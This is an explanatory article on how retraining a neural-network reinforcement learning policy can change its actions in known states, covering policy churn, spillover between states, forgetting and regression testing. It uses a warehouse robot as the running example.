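# Retraining a neural-network reinforcement learning policy: changed actions in known states, earlier safety evidence and regression testing

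## What does it mean for a policy to take a new action in a known state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called the agent, interacts with an environment. At each step the agent observes the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that indicates how good the result was. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Engineers sometimes retrain this network after it has gone into use, and the retrained network can then act differently in situations that the old one handled well.

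A warehouse robot, for example, might carry boxes down aisles where people also walk. Several times a second it reads its sensors and picks one of two actions, "brake" or "go". The state is the situation at that moment: the robot's speed, its distance from the nearest person, and the direction that person is walking. The designers give the robot a small reward for every metre it moves towards the packing station and a large negative reward for coming too close to anyone. One complete run from the loading bay is an episode. In *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing agents of this kind, an episode ends when the agent completes the task, fails, or reaches a time limit. For the robot, this means delivering the box, hitting something, or taking too long.

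A reward scores a single step, and a robot trained to maximise only the next reward would never brake for a person five metres away. Training therefore aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) uses a discount of 0.99 per step, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Two steps of needless braking would therefore reduce the robot's return slightly.

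*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines the value of a state as the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. An action value, Q(s, a), is the reward the agent can expect to accumulate if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so if a robot's estimates are 5.1 for "brake" and 4.9 for "go", it brakes.

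When there are only a few states, a program can keep these scores in a table, with one entry for each state and action. Sensor readings come in far too many combinations for a table, so a neural network computes the scores from the readings and its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. (Some networks output a probability for each action directly instead of scores.) Training changes the weights, and because the network uses the same weights for every state, a change made for one aisle can alter the action chosen in another.

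### What is new about the action

Here, a new action is one that the retrained policy chooses in a state where the old policy chose a different one. The set of available actions stays the same, so the robot can choose "brake" or "go" both before and after retraining. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), a paper on updating policies safely, also keeps the states and actions the same, while the way the environment responds to an action may differ.

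Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, put a number on the change. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the old policy takes action a in state s, and π′(a|s) for the retrained one. The change in that state is

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

which is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. For greedy policies it is 1 if the top-scoring action has switched and 0 if it has not. Averaged over a set of states, it gives the share of them in which the robot's choice switched. The answer depends heavily on which states go into the average. A log of a month's driving consists mostly of empty aisles, and a low figure there is compatible with a high one for the states in which a person stood within three metres.

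Comparing action probabilities also helps separate the effects of retraining from chance, since many policies pick their actions partly at random. An ε-greedy policy takes the top-scoring action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. A Boltzmann policy gives each action a probability that rises with its score. For scores of 4.9 and 5.1, Murphy calculates that an ε-greedy policy with ε at 0.1 takes the better action 95% of the time, and a Boltzmann policy at a standard setting only 55%. The Boltzmann robot would "go" 45% of the time and "brake" 55% of the time in the same state, without any retraining. Two draws from that policy disagree about half the time, so an engineer learns almost nothing about the effect of retraining by comparing one logged action with one from the retrained robot.

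Suppose retraining shifts the scores slightly, to 5.05 for "go" and 4.95 for "brake". The ε-greedy robot, which used to brake 95% of the time, now goes 95% of the time, so W is 0.9. For the Boltzmann robot, the probability of "go" rises only from 0.45 to 0.53. The scores shift by the same amount for both robots, but the ε-greedy robot's behaviour changes more than ten times as much. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this complication by defining safety for greedy deployment, in which the agent always takes its most probable action.

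The robot may respond badly to a state it has never met, such as its first encounter with a forklift, but there is no earlier response to compare with. An engineer could feed the forklift reading to both the old and new networks and find that their outputs differ, yet nobody ever tried the old network's output in that state, so no evidence of good behaviour is lost.

### When a state counts as known

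A known state is one that the old policy met in training, testing or operation, and for which its action was recorded. Taken literally, this definition would exclude almost every state in daily operation. For example, if a laser scanner measures the nearest person at 2.314 metres, the robot may never again record exactly that distance together with the same speed and angle.

An engineer can store a logged reading, feed it to both the old network and the retrained one, and compare their actions without waiting for the same situation to recur in the warehouse. The stored reading must be the one the network received after any filtering, because a change in the filter can change the action even if the weights stay the same. Treating nearby readings as the same state is a looser alternative, but it can mislead. Suppose the old policy switched from "go" to "brake" at 2.3 metres. It would already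 go at 2.31 metres and brake at 2.29, so an engineer who grouped the two readings together would see a change where there was none. Some grouping is still unavoidable, because a claim such as "the robot brakes for people within two metres" covers countless readings that no log contains.

Cameras create the opposite problem, called perceptual aliasing, in which one input stands for several situations. Murphy's example is an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each of which may call for a different action. The robot can face the same problem at the end of an aisle, where shelving hides whether a person is about to step out. The pixels are identical whether or not someone is there, so a policy that sees only the current image has to treat both cases alike. If the old policy braked at this image and the retrained one goes, the change saves a few seconds when nobody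 is there but may injure someone when a person steps out. In a log that holds only images, both cases would count as one known state, and if nobody happened to be behind the shelf during the logged runs, the change would look like an improvement. In a simulator the engineer can store the full situation with the image, but in a real warehouse that is often impossible.

Designers commonly deal with hidden information by giving the policy a memory. The simplest method, frame stacking, feeds the network the last few images together. A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step that summarizes what came before. If a robot with such a network saw a person walk behind the shelf two seconds ago, it can brake at an image where it would otherwise go. The same weights can then produce different actions for the same image, so identifying a known state requires the history as well as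 the image.

To check whether a retrained policy acts differently in a known state, an engineer needs only a few stored frames if the policy uses frame stacking. If the policy is recurrent, the engineer has to run the recorded episode through the retrained network from the beginning, because the internal state depends on the weights, and new weights may encode the same past in different numbers. Even this comparison is flawed, because the recorded history contains the old policy's actions. If the retrained policy would have braked the robot three seconds earlier, the robot would never have reached this state with this history.

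### Where the new weights come from

Retraining is any training that produces new weights for a policy already tested or in use, often starting from the old weights. *AeroRSI* (2026) describes retraining of this kind for drones that follow directions given in language. Each round starts from the previous round's policy and trains it on repairs, which are corrected actions for the points where a flight went wrong. According to the paper, a policy trained only on repairs tends to change its behaviour in states that needed no repair, because it learns the frequent turns in the repairs and makes them during the rest of the flight. The drone learns by imitating corrections rather than from a reward, so the method is related to reinforcement learning but is not an example of it.

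*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) reports a case from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers started with a policy learned from a fixed set of recorded data and continued training it by interaction, using a common algorithm called soft actor-critic. After 10,000 updates, they checked states sampled from the original data and found that the policy had shifted towards actions that the first network had scored highly but the first policy had not preferred. They suspect that inflated scores for unseen states cause much of the trouble in fine-tuning, but this shift occurred in states that were already in the data.

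A team can also discard the old weights and retrain from the start with the same recipe but a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn from demonstrations, the seed set the initial weights of two policies trained from scratch, but for two pretrained policies it affected only the order of the data and the noise. The seed may still have affected how the pretrained policies behaved. With 50 demonstrations, versions of the pretrained model SmolVLA trained with four different seeds failed to start moving in 1, 0, 5 and 2 of ten attempts, a difference of borderline statistical significance. For ACT, one of the policies trained from scratch, results varied between seeds no more than chance would explain. The same saved weights also scored differently in two runs on the same ten placements,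 so a changed test score is weak evidence of changed actions.

The random seed has long been known to cause trouble in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2018 work by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. Learning curves track reward, however, and two robots can earn the same reward while braking in different places. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats each finished policy as a random draw from the training algorithm and compares how such policies behave in the states they visit. On this view, retraining from scratch gives a second draw, with no particular connection to the policy that passed the tests.

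Finally, a robot may keep learning while it works, with its weights changing more slowly than its actions. There is then no single old policy, because the version that braked correctly at the loading bay on Monday is slightly different from the one that drives past without braking on Friday. To compare them, the operator needs to save copies of the weights and record in each log entry which copy was in use.

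### When a changed action is a fault

Retraining is meant to change what a robot does. Anisimov and colleagues name two usual reasons for an update, a shift in how the environment behaves and a change in goals, and either can make a different action correct. If the warehouse gets a smoother floor, the robot needs more room to stop, so "brake" becomes correct at a distance where "go" used to be. If the old robot stopped for every coat on a hook, a switch from "brake" to "go" in front of coats is the change the owner wanted.

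Other changes make no difference to safety. *SafeAdapt* labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its available actions is unsafe, and the remaining actions form its safe set. If a robot had a third action, "crawl", both "brake" and "crawl" might be in the safe set at two metres from a person, and switching between them would at worst delay the robot slightly. The label depends only on the next step, so an action in the safe set can still lead to harm later. Some actions are also redundant, with the same outcome under different names, but most of the switches that Schaul and colleagues studied in Atari video games were not between redundant actions.

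The remaining case is a regression, where the retrained policy fails in a state that the old one handled successfully. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) provides useful terms for counting such changes in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A positive flip is an input that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and a negative flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the share of all inputs that are negative flips. Suppose the old robot acted acceptably in 950 of 1,000 logged states and the retrained one in 960. That could result from 10 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 50 positive flips and 40 negative ones, a negative flip rate of 4%. The averages would be the same in both cases.

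This bookkeeping carries over only partly to policies. An input to a classifier normally has one correct label, whereas a robot can have several acceptable actions in a state, and whether its choice was acceptable may become clear only at the end of the episode. Old verdicts also become outdated. *DreamTest* treats failure labels recorded during training as stale and reruns those cases with the final agent. Anyone who retrains the warehouse robot therefore has three questions to answer: why its actions change in states that the retraining did not target, how much of the earlier safety evidence still holds for the new weights, and what to test before it drives among people again.

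## Why can a weight update change the action in a state the policy already handled?

Suppose the warehouse robot kept its scores in a lookup table. If it drove past a coat on a hook and the result was better than expected, training would raise the entry for "go" at the coat. The entries for a person standing in the aisle would not change, so the robot would still brake for the person.

To raise the score of "go" at the coat, training must change neural-network weights that also help set the score of "go" in front of the person. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) uses a matrix to record how a training step on each state changes the predicted value of every state. For a table, only the diagonal is non-zero. For a function with a single adjustable number, every row is the same, because any update changes the value of every state.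 Real networks fall between these two cases.

### How far one update spreads

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive a formula for this spillover. When the robot takes action a in state s, training compares the score Q(s, a) with a target, which is the reward r plus the discounted score of the best action in the next state s′. The difference is the training error:

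δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where γ is the discount and the maximum runs over the actions a′. Training then moves the weights θ by

Δθ = α δ ∇Q(s, a)

Here α is the step size, and ∇Q(s, a) is the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how quickly the score rises as that weight increases. Now take another state s̄ and an action ā that the update did not involve. If the weights move only a little, the score there changes by roughly ∇Q(s̄, ā) · Δθ: multiply each entry of the gradient by the movement of its weight, and add up the results. Substituting Δθ gives

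Q_new(s̄, ā) − Q_old(s̄, ā) ≈ α × δ × [∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)]

The engineer chooses the step size α. Halving it halves the effect of one update on other states, but also the amount the network learns about the coat from that update.

When the score already matches its target, the training error δ is zero and the update changes no weights, so scores stay the same in every state. The error tends to be large at the start of retraining, when the floor, the reward or the traffic has changed and the old scores no longer match their targets.

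The bracket is the inner product of the two gradients. It is large when both scores depend strongly on the same weights, zero when they share none, and negative when raising one score lowers the other. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) describes it as a common first-order measure of interference, which is the effect of training on one input on predictions for another. Two states can have a large inner product and still call for different actions. For example, a robot should drive past a coat but brake for a person, even though the two may have a similar height and outline and the network may process them in much the same way.

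The formula covers one small step of plain gradient descent. Many training programs also use momentum or adapt the step size for each weight, so Lyle and colleagues measured outputs before and after a step instead of relying on gradients. The inner product also changes as training changes the weights. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) proves that it stays constant in the limit of an infinitely wide network, but real networks are finite. An engineer therefore cannot predict the result of 10,000 updates from the inner product calculated for the old weights.

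### When the spillover changes the action

A greedy robot changes its action only if the order of the scores changes. If every score in a state rises by 0.2, the robot does what it did before. The condition for a new action in state s̄ is

(rise in the rival's score) − (rise in the current action's score) > action gap

where the action gap is the difference between the best and second-best scores before the update.

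State A is the person in the aisle, and state B is the coat. Two features describe each state, and each action has its own pair of weights, which multiply the features to give a score. State A has features (1, 0) and state B has (0.8, 0.6). In A, "brake" scores 1.00 and "go" scores 0.95, so the robot brakes, with an action gap of 0.05. The robot then drives past the coat, and training makes one update on "go" in B, with an error of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2. The gradient of a linear score is the list of features, so the inner product of the gradients in A and B is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The update raises "go" in A by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, to 1.03. "Brake" still scores 1.00, so the robot now drives on towards the person. If each score were stored in a separate table entry, "go" in A would have stayed at 0.95.

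With an error of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the score for "go" in A would have risen by only 0.048 and the robot would still have braked, though a second update at the coat would have changed its action to "go". In a deep network the two actions usually share weights, so the score for "brake" would also change. If "brake" rose by 0.04 while "go" rose by 0.08, "go" would gain only 0.04 on "brake" and the action would stay the same.

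Researchers call such a change, in a state that the update was not aimed at, policy churn. Schaul and colleagues looked for its causes in agents that play Atari games. Churn fell substantially when they used advantage learning, which lowers the scores of inferior actions and so widens the action gaps. It also dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function partway through training. They propose that rapid churn needs both a network in which any update can affect all states and noisy learning, for example from small batches of data. The coat example is linear and has only one update, so it leaves out most of what drives churn in a deep network.

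*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that a network with zero interference between states cannot extrapolate to new ones at all, so an engineer cannot solve the problem by removing it. The same interference that spoils the robot's response to the person in A also lets it brake for someone in a yellow jacket after training on people in blue jackets.

A weight update made for one state can change the action in another, even if it changes the scores there only slightly. Lyle and colleagues found that value networks trained on Atari games with frequent rewards came to resemble lookup tables, with updates on one state having little effect on others. Schaul and colleagues found rapid churn, meaning frequent changes in the highest-scoring action, in the same family of agents. The two results are compatible if the top actions' scores are so close in many states that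 a small change reorders them.

### Why a small action gap can hide a serious risk

When two actions have close scores, switching between them may have little effect on return. If the scores were exact, taking "go" once in state A instead of "brake" would lower the return by 0.05 on average. Schaul and colleagues also point out that many different policies can earn the same return. For instance, moving left has no effect while a game character is falling, and going up and then left can lead to the same place as going left and then up. An agent can therefore keep changing its actions and still play very well.

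However, the scores are only estimates, and they can easily miss rare harm. Suppose that driving on at this distance injures someone once in 2,000 passes, and that the designers set a penalty of 1,000 for an injury. The average penalty is then 0.5 per pass. In 500 training passes, there is a 78% chance that no injury happens. In that case, nothing in the data lowers the score for "go", so the estimate stays at 0.95 although the true value is 0.45. The estimated gap is 0.05, while the true gap is 0.55.

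A careful old policy makes this error more likely, because a robot that always brakes for people records no examples of driving on. The score for "go" in state A then comes almost entirely from other states. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a toy experiment in which the value network had to score actions missing from its data. The action was a number between −5 and 5, the reward had peaks at −2 and 2, and the recorded actions all lay between −3 and 0. The value network overestimated actions outside that range. A policy with a narrow spread of choices still found the peak at −2. With the bonus for randomness raised from 0.1 to 0.15, the policy tried a wider range of actions, shifted towards the overestimated ones and no longer followed the real reward.

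### A revised reward

A change in the reward can change the action without any spillover. Suppose the owner wants faster deliveries and subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every step, and braking for the person adds six steps to the run. Ignoring the discount, "brake" loses 0.06 relative to "go". This is more than the action gap of 0.05, so the policy switches to "go". A lookup table would also switch once training had updated its entries for the new reward. The robot would be following its new reward correctly, and the fault would be in the reward, which still gives too little weight to the risk to the person.

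Doubling every reward, by contrast, doubles both scores and keeps their order the same. But the network still has to learn the doubled scores, and its errors during training are large enough to cause spillover.

A slight change in reward can also make a policy worse in states that it rarely reaches. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, identify such a change as one common reason why a policy starts a new round of training slightly wrong in the states it visits most often. While training corrects the policy's actions in those states, its actions in the rarely reached states can get worse.

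### Training data that leave out old situations

Ordinary training corrects some of its own spillover. If the score for "go" rises too high in front of a person, the robot will sooner or later drive at a person in the simulator and receive a penalty, and training will lower the score again. This correction depends on people appearing in the data. If the owner retrains the robot on night-shift logs from empty aisles, thousands of small updates can shift the scores it would use in front of a person, and no penalty corrects them. This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

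In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in perpendicular bays, then in bays at 25° and 50°, and finally in parallel bays, with 500,000 steps on each. They compared three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from data its latest policy has just collected. Drama trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment. Soft actor-critic keeps old steps in a replay buffer and reuses them.

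PPO and Drama became much worse at perpendicular parking as soon as training moved on to the 25° bays. By the end, PPO's success rates on the first three tasks were on average 0.9 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than just after it trained on each. Soft actor-critic kept its perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million. Its buffer held one million steps, so it started to discard the perpendicular data after step one million and had lost half of them when performance began to fall. Agents that practised the tasks in random order did about as well on each as agents trained on one task alone, so the network could have stored all four skills. Nolle and colleagues measured success rates, so their results show that enough actions changed to ruin the parking, but not how many.

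A familiar situation can also be missing from the new training data because the agent has not reached it yet. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a simulated robot arm that could remove a bolt and push an object around a wall. They then gave it a longer task, in which it first had to hammer in a nail and push another object into place. It could not practise the later stages until it had learned these early ones, and while it was learning them, it lost the skills it had started with. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost exactly as well as training from scratch. A warehouse robot that has to start from an unfamiliar loading bay could lose its braking behaviour in the same way, during the hours of training before it first reaches an aisle with people in it.

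Forgetting also occurs in large pretrained models, though reinforcement learning may cause less of it than other methods. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, on language tasks and simulated robot tasks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with less loss of earlier abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the old and new models, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process images and text on a newer and more varied set of reasoning tasks, and found that standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. Training methods commonly penalise KL divergence, but they measure it on data from the current task, whereas forgetting comes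 from changed behaviour on earlier tasks. For the robot retrained at night, such a penalty would limit changes to its behaviour in empty aisles but not around people.

### Errors that feed back into training

The target in the training error includes the network's own score for the next state. A mistake in one state can therefore spread to the states that lead to it, as well as through shared gradients. In the example, an update on a coat raised the best score in state A from 1.00 to 1.03. In state C, one step earlier, the robot turns into the aisle. With a discount of 0.99, the target for turning in rises by about 0.03, although nothing about the aisle has improved. The next update in C trains the network toward this inflated target and also changes scores in other states.

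Lyle and colleagues show mathematically that when training leaves out some states but still uses their scores as targets, the predictions in those states influence learning in the trained ones and can make it unstable. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* describes the same kind of influence from newly explored states on known ones. A robot that starts using a new corridor may thus learn wrong scores there, and these errors may then distort its scores in the aisles it already handled.

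When the policy and the value function are separate networks, errors can also pass between them. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect. An update to the value network changes scores outside the batch, which changes how the policy is updated. The changed policy then picks different actions for the next targets, which biases the value network's next update.

Changing the agent's actions also changes the data it collects. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) shows this with PPO in Four Rooms, a small maze. PPO changed its policy immediately, using early, inaccurate value estimates, and the new policy avoided the parts of the maze whose data would have corrected those estimates. By around iteration 80, it had lost much of what it had learned.

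If the robot underrates an aisle, it stops going there and never gets the experience that would correct the error. If it overrates "go" in front of people, it will get that experience by driving at them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a working warehouse.

Feedback makes churn worse, but spillover from noisy updates can cause it without feedback. Schaul and colleagues took trained Atari agents and continued their training on data from a fixed policy, so that changed actions could not change the data. Churn remained high, and it stayed at a similar level when they also replaced the moving targets with the returns the agent had actually received.

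### A new random seed

When a team retrains from scratch with a new seed, the order of the data alone can change the result. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that the choice and order of batches affect a network's final outputs even in the idealised case of constant inner products. In a state with an action gap of 0.05, "brake" may score slightly higher in one run and "go" in the next.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports large differences between separately trained policies on 18 simulated control tasks, although the policies earned high returns. In one task, a running robot started with a small hop under one policy, by walking under another, and with a medium-sized hop that led into a larger jump under a third. The paper also proves that if the scores from two runs of a Boltzmann policy differ by at most D in some state, the KL divergence between their action probabilities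 there is at most 2D/T, where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choices more random as it rises. With D at 0.1, the limit is 0.2 for a temperature of 1 and 20 for a temperature of 0.01. The limit therefore barely constrains a policy with a temperature near zero, which is almost greedy.

New weights do not always change a policy's actions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found sets of policies that visited the same states and chose the same actions there, but relied on different input features. Combinations of these policies were more robust than single policies when conditions changed, so the policies must have acted differently in some states under the new conditions. If they had always agreed, a combination would have behaved just like any one of them.

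### Policies that output probabilities or continuous actions

Many robots use a policy network that outputs an action directly, such as a speed, with no list of scores to compare. The spillover formula then has almost the same form. Tang and Berseth give it for a policy π that outputs one definite action in each state:

π_new(s̄) − π_old(s̄) ≈ α × [∇π(s̄) · ∇π(s)] × (slope of Q with respect to the action in s)

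The slope replaces the training error. It is positive if the value network predicts a higher return for a slightly higher speed. With a step size of 0.2, an inner product of 0.8 and a slope of 0.5 at the coat, the robot's speed near the person rises by 0.08 metres per second, for example from 0.30 to 0.38.

There is no action gap here to keep the action unchanged, so almost every update changes it a little. If the maximum speed at which the robot can still stop in time is 0.35 metres per second, this one update has made the robot unsafe. If the maximum is 0.60, the robot is still safe, but the next few updates may push its speed above that limit.

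A policy that outputs probabilities also changes gradually. Suppose the robot chooses "go" with a probability of 1% in state A and "brake" otherwise. With a Boltzmann policy at a temperature of 1, raising the score of "go" by 1.1 relative to "brake" increases that probability to about 3%. An engineer who compares only the most likely action before and after the update would still see "brake", although the robot now chooses "go" about three times as often. If the deployed policy always takes the most likely action, the gap condition applies again. PPO limits how far the probabilities move in each round of training, but Tang and Berseth point out that the limit applies only to states in the current batch.

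It is less clear whether such policies churn less in practice. Tang and Berseth found less churn in soft actor-critic and TD3, a related algorithm for continuous actions, than in an agent that picks the top-scoring action. They suggest that separate policy and value networks help, but note that the simulated walking tasks used for these two algorithms may also be smoother than the small video games used for the other agent. Lyle and colleagues found that an update on one state affects other states more in networks trained directly on the policy than in networks trained on values. Schaul and colleagues did not study such agents in depth, but one preliminary result suggested that some of them can also have high churn.

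## How often do actions change in practice?

In 2022, Schaul and colleagues named policy churn and were the first to measure it systematically. They trained two agents on 15 Atari games, with three random seeds per game, and recorded how often a single weight update changed the top-scoring action.

### After a single update

Agents of this kind keep two copies of the value network. Training changes the online network at every update. The target network, which supplies the scores for the training targets, is an older copy that the program refreshes from time to time. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks one update after each refresh, when they differed by only that update. They gave both networks the same batch of states from the agent's stored experience and measured the fraction of states in which their top actions differed. This fraction is W for greedy policies, averaged over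 the batch.

The first agent, DoubleDQN, has a network with 1.7 million weights and learns from 32 game steps per update. On average, one update changed its top action in about 9% of states. The second agent, R2D2, has a recurrent network with 5.5 million weights and learns from 2,560 steps per update. On average, one update changed its top action in about 6% of states. The agents also differ in their optimisers, treatment of rewards and number of available actions, so the changes in top action probably do not depend on any one of these choices. In a preliminary test on six levels of DM-Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds, R2D2 changed its top action in about 20% of states per update.

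Few people in the field expected rates like these. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the top action in 10% of states. Three of them had helped invent DQN, the algorithm both agents build on. The answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, with a median of 1,000. The measured value was about 1. The survey was informal, but a thousandfold error matters in practice. An engineer who shared the median view might give a tested robot 100 more updates and expect its action to change in about 1% of states.

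Churn was usually highest early in training, but it continued after scores levelled off. Agents then still changed their top action in about 5% of states per update, even in Pong, where their play was arguably optimal, though churn did eventually decline in Pong runs without random exploration. Low churn also did not mean that a policy was good. In the game Freeway, two of three runs collapsed to a score of zero and churned much less than the one that succeeded.

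### Between two checkpoints

A new release is usually many updates away from the old one, so the rate for a single update doesn't show how often actions change between releases. For R2D2, Schaul and colleagues also compared policies that were up to 100 updates apart. The share of states with a different top action rose quickly and then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. The policy differed from the original only slightly more after 100 updates than after 20.

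If each update changed the action in a new random 6% of states and no action ever switched back, the share of states with a changed action would reach 71% after 20 updates and more than 99% after 100. The measured curve flattens much earlier, which fits the researchers' suggestion that churn affects only a subset of states, where the top action switches repeatedly.

This affects how an engineer should read a comparison between two releases. Suppose a warehouse robot's retrained policy chooses a different action from the old policy in 30% of logged states. If the old policy already differed in 25% of those logged states from a copy saved 20 updates earlier, most of the 30% may be ordinary churn that has little to do with the new training data. Changes caused by churn could still be dangerous, for example if the robot no longer brakes for a person.

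The 20% to 60% range comes from agents that were still learning a game from scratch, with 18 available actions, and may not apply to retraining a policy that has already been trained. In a preliminary test with an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy alongside a value function, Schaul and colleagues found churn comparable to that of their other agents, but it fell to zero as the step size did. A policy can therefore look stable at the end of training because its last updates were tiny. If retraining starts with larger steps, the churn is likely to return.

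### In which states the action changes

An average of 9% would be harmless if all the changes fell in states where the choice of action makes no difference. Checking this requires the true value of every action, which nobody can compute for Atari. Schaul and colleagues therefore used Catch, a toy game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Catch has so few states that they could calculate the exact values and compare them with the policy changes, averaged over 1,000 seeds.

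Once the agent had learned to play perfectly, most changes occurred while the ball was high up and the paddle had plenty of time to get into position. When the ball was diagonally next to the paddle and only one move would catch it, the action rarely changed. Changes in these critical states became even rarer as training went on.

This is the study's most reassuring result for safety, but it depends on conditions that a warehouse may not meet. In Catch, the agent repeatedly visits the critical states during training, and a wrong move there soon makes it miss the ball. A robot retrained on empty aisles gets no such correction for wrong moves near people, and its estimated action gaps may not reflect rare harm.

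The Atari evidence is less direct. Scores stayed level while the actions kept changing, which means many of the changes must have had little effect on the score. But a game score doesn't measure harm separately. Similarly, a warehouse robot could deliver as many boxes as before while passing closer to people.

### Testing the possible causes

Schaul and colleagues first checked whether the agents were just swapping actions that do the same thing. They gave R2D2 three copies of each of its 18 actions, without indicating which were copies. If churn consisted of swaps between equivalent actions, most switches would have been between copies of the same action, but they found no such pattern.

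In another test, the researchers trained DoubleDQN on five games for 50 million frames, then continued training with all but the last one to four layers frozen. The policy churned more when more layers could change. Churn fell most when only the final layer could change, which made the trainable part a linear function. Churn stayed high even on data from a fixed policy, so an engineer cannot count on a fixed set of logs to prevent it during retraining.

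These rates are unusually high. When Schaul and colleagues solved Catch by exact calculation, without a neural network, the policy changed by a total of 0.09 per state over the whole process. A small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits switched its label for the average image about ten times in 1,000 to 10,000 updates, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of images per update. DQN makes about ten million updates, so at a rate of 10% the top action in an average state changes a million times during training.

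### Why agents may benefit from churn

Churn can help an agent learn. In a nearly deterministic game, a greedy agent with a fixed policy would repeat the same moves, so designers normally add a small share of random actions. Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions from DoubleDQN after the early phase of training, and in many games it still learned well. They then kept the random actions but removed the churn by having the agent act with the target network, which changes only once every 120,000 frames. This sometimes reduced its scores. When they removed both the random actions and the churn, performance collapsed in most games.

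The agents had much more churn than they needed. An agent that acted with a copy of its network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, kept most of the benefit of churn. Advantage learning, which reduces churn by widening the gaps between action values, scored higher than the ordinary method even without random actions. R2D2 relied more on random actions, and without them its exploration seemed to suffer in about half of the games. Tang and Berseth later found that a method for reducing churn improved learning across a range of tasks and algorithms.

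Schaul and colleagues speculate that designers may have unknowingly selected for churn over the years by keeping the settings that explored well, though they have no evidence for this. If they are right, standard training settings suit an agent that is still looking for a good policy, but a robot that already brakes correctly has much less to gain from frequent changes of action.

### When one update lowers the return

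The Atari agents changed many actions without losing points, but in other tasks a single update can ruin a good policy. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as the forces on a robot's joints. It found that popular algorithms pass through regions of weight space where one update can lead to a wide range of returns.

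*Moments Matter* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes how to measure how much a policy's return after an update depends on the batch of data used. Starting from one set of saved weights, the researcher draws a random batch, makes an update and records the return of the resulting policy. Repeating this from the same weights with other batches gives a distribution of returns. A wider spread means the return depends more on the batch.

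Suppose two warehouse robots each complete 98 of 100 test runs, and 50 different single updates are then tried separately on each robot's original policy. For the first robot, all 50 updated policies complete at least 95 runs. For the second, 45 do, but the other five complete fewer than 40. Both robots had the same score on the ordinary test, although the second is far riskier to retrain. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* describes this difference as a hidden dimension of policy quality.

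Rahn and colleagues also found simple paths through weight space that lead to more stable policies, and developed a procedure for following them. According to *Moments Matter*, keeping the spread narrow during training can improve stability, but estimating it directly takes a lot of computation for complex tasks.

The training method may affect how much change a policy can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) took policies that had solved their tasks, made 64 copies of each with altered weights, and measured how large the alteration had to be before half of the copies could no longer solve the task. For policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying out many altered copies of it, this size was typically 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as for policies trained with PPO, depending on the exact criterion. The tasks were small control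 problems and grid worlds. A training update moves the weights in a particular direction, so the ratio does not show how many updates a policy can tolerate.

### Returning to the original environment

Engineers usually retrain a policy because its environment has changed, and they need to know whether the retrained policy can still do the original job. In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) checked this on four standard control tasks, including CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright.

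They first trained an agent in the normal version of a task. Then they changed two physical settings, such as pole length and cart friction, and continued training in the altered version for up to half the original training time. They stopped earlier if the agent's average reward came within 20% of the original standard, which they counted as successful adaptation. They then put the adapted agent back in the normal version and counted a regression if its average reward was more than 5% below the standard.

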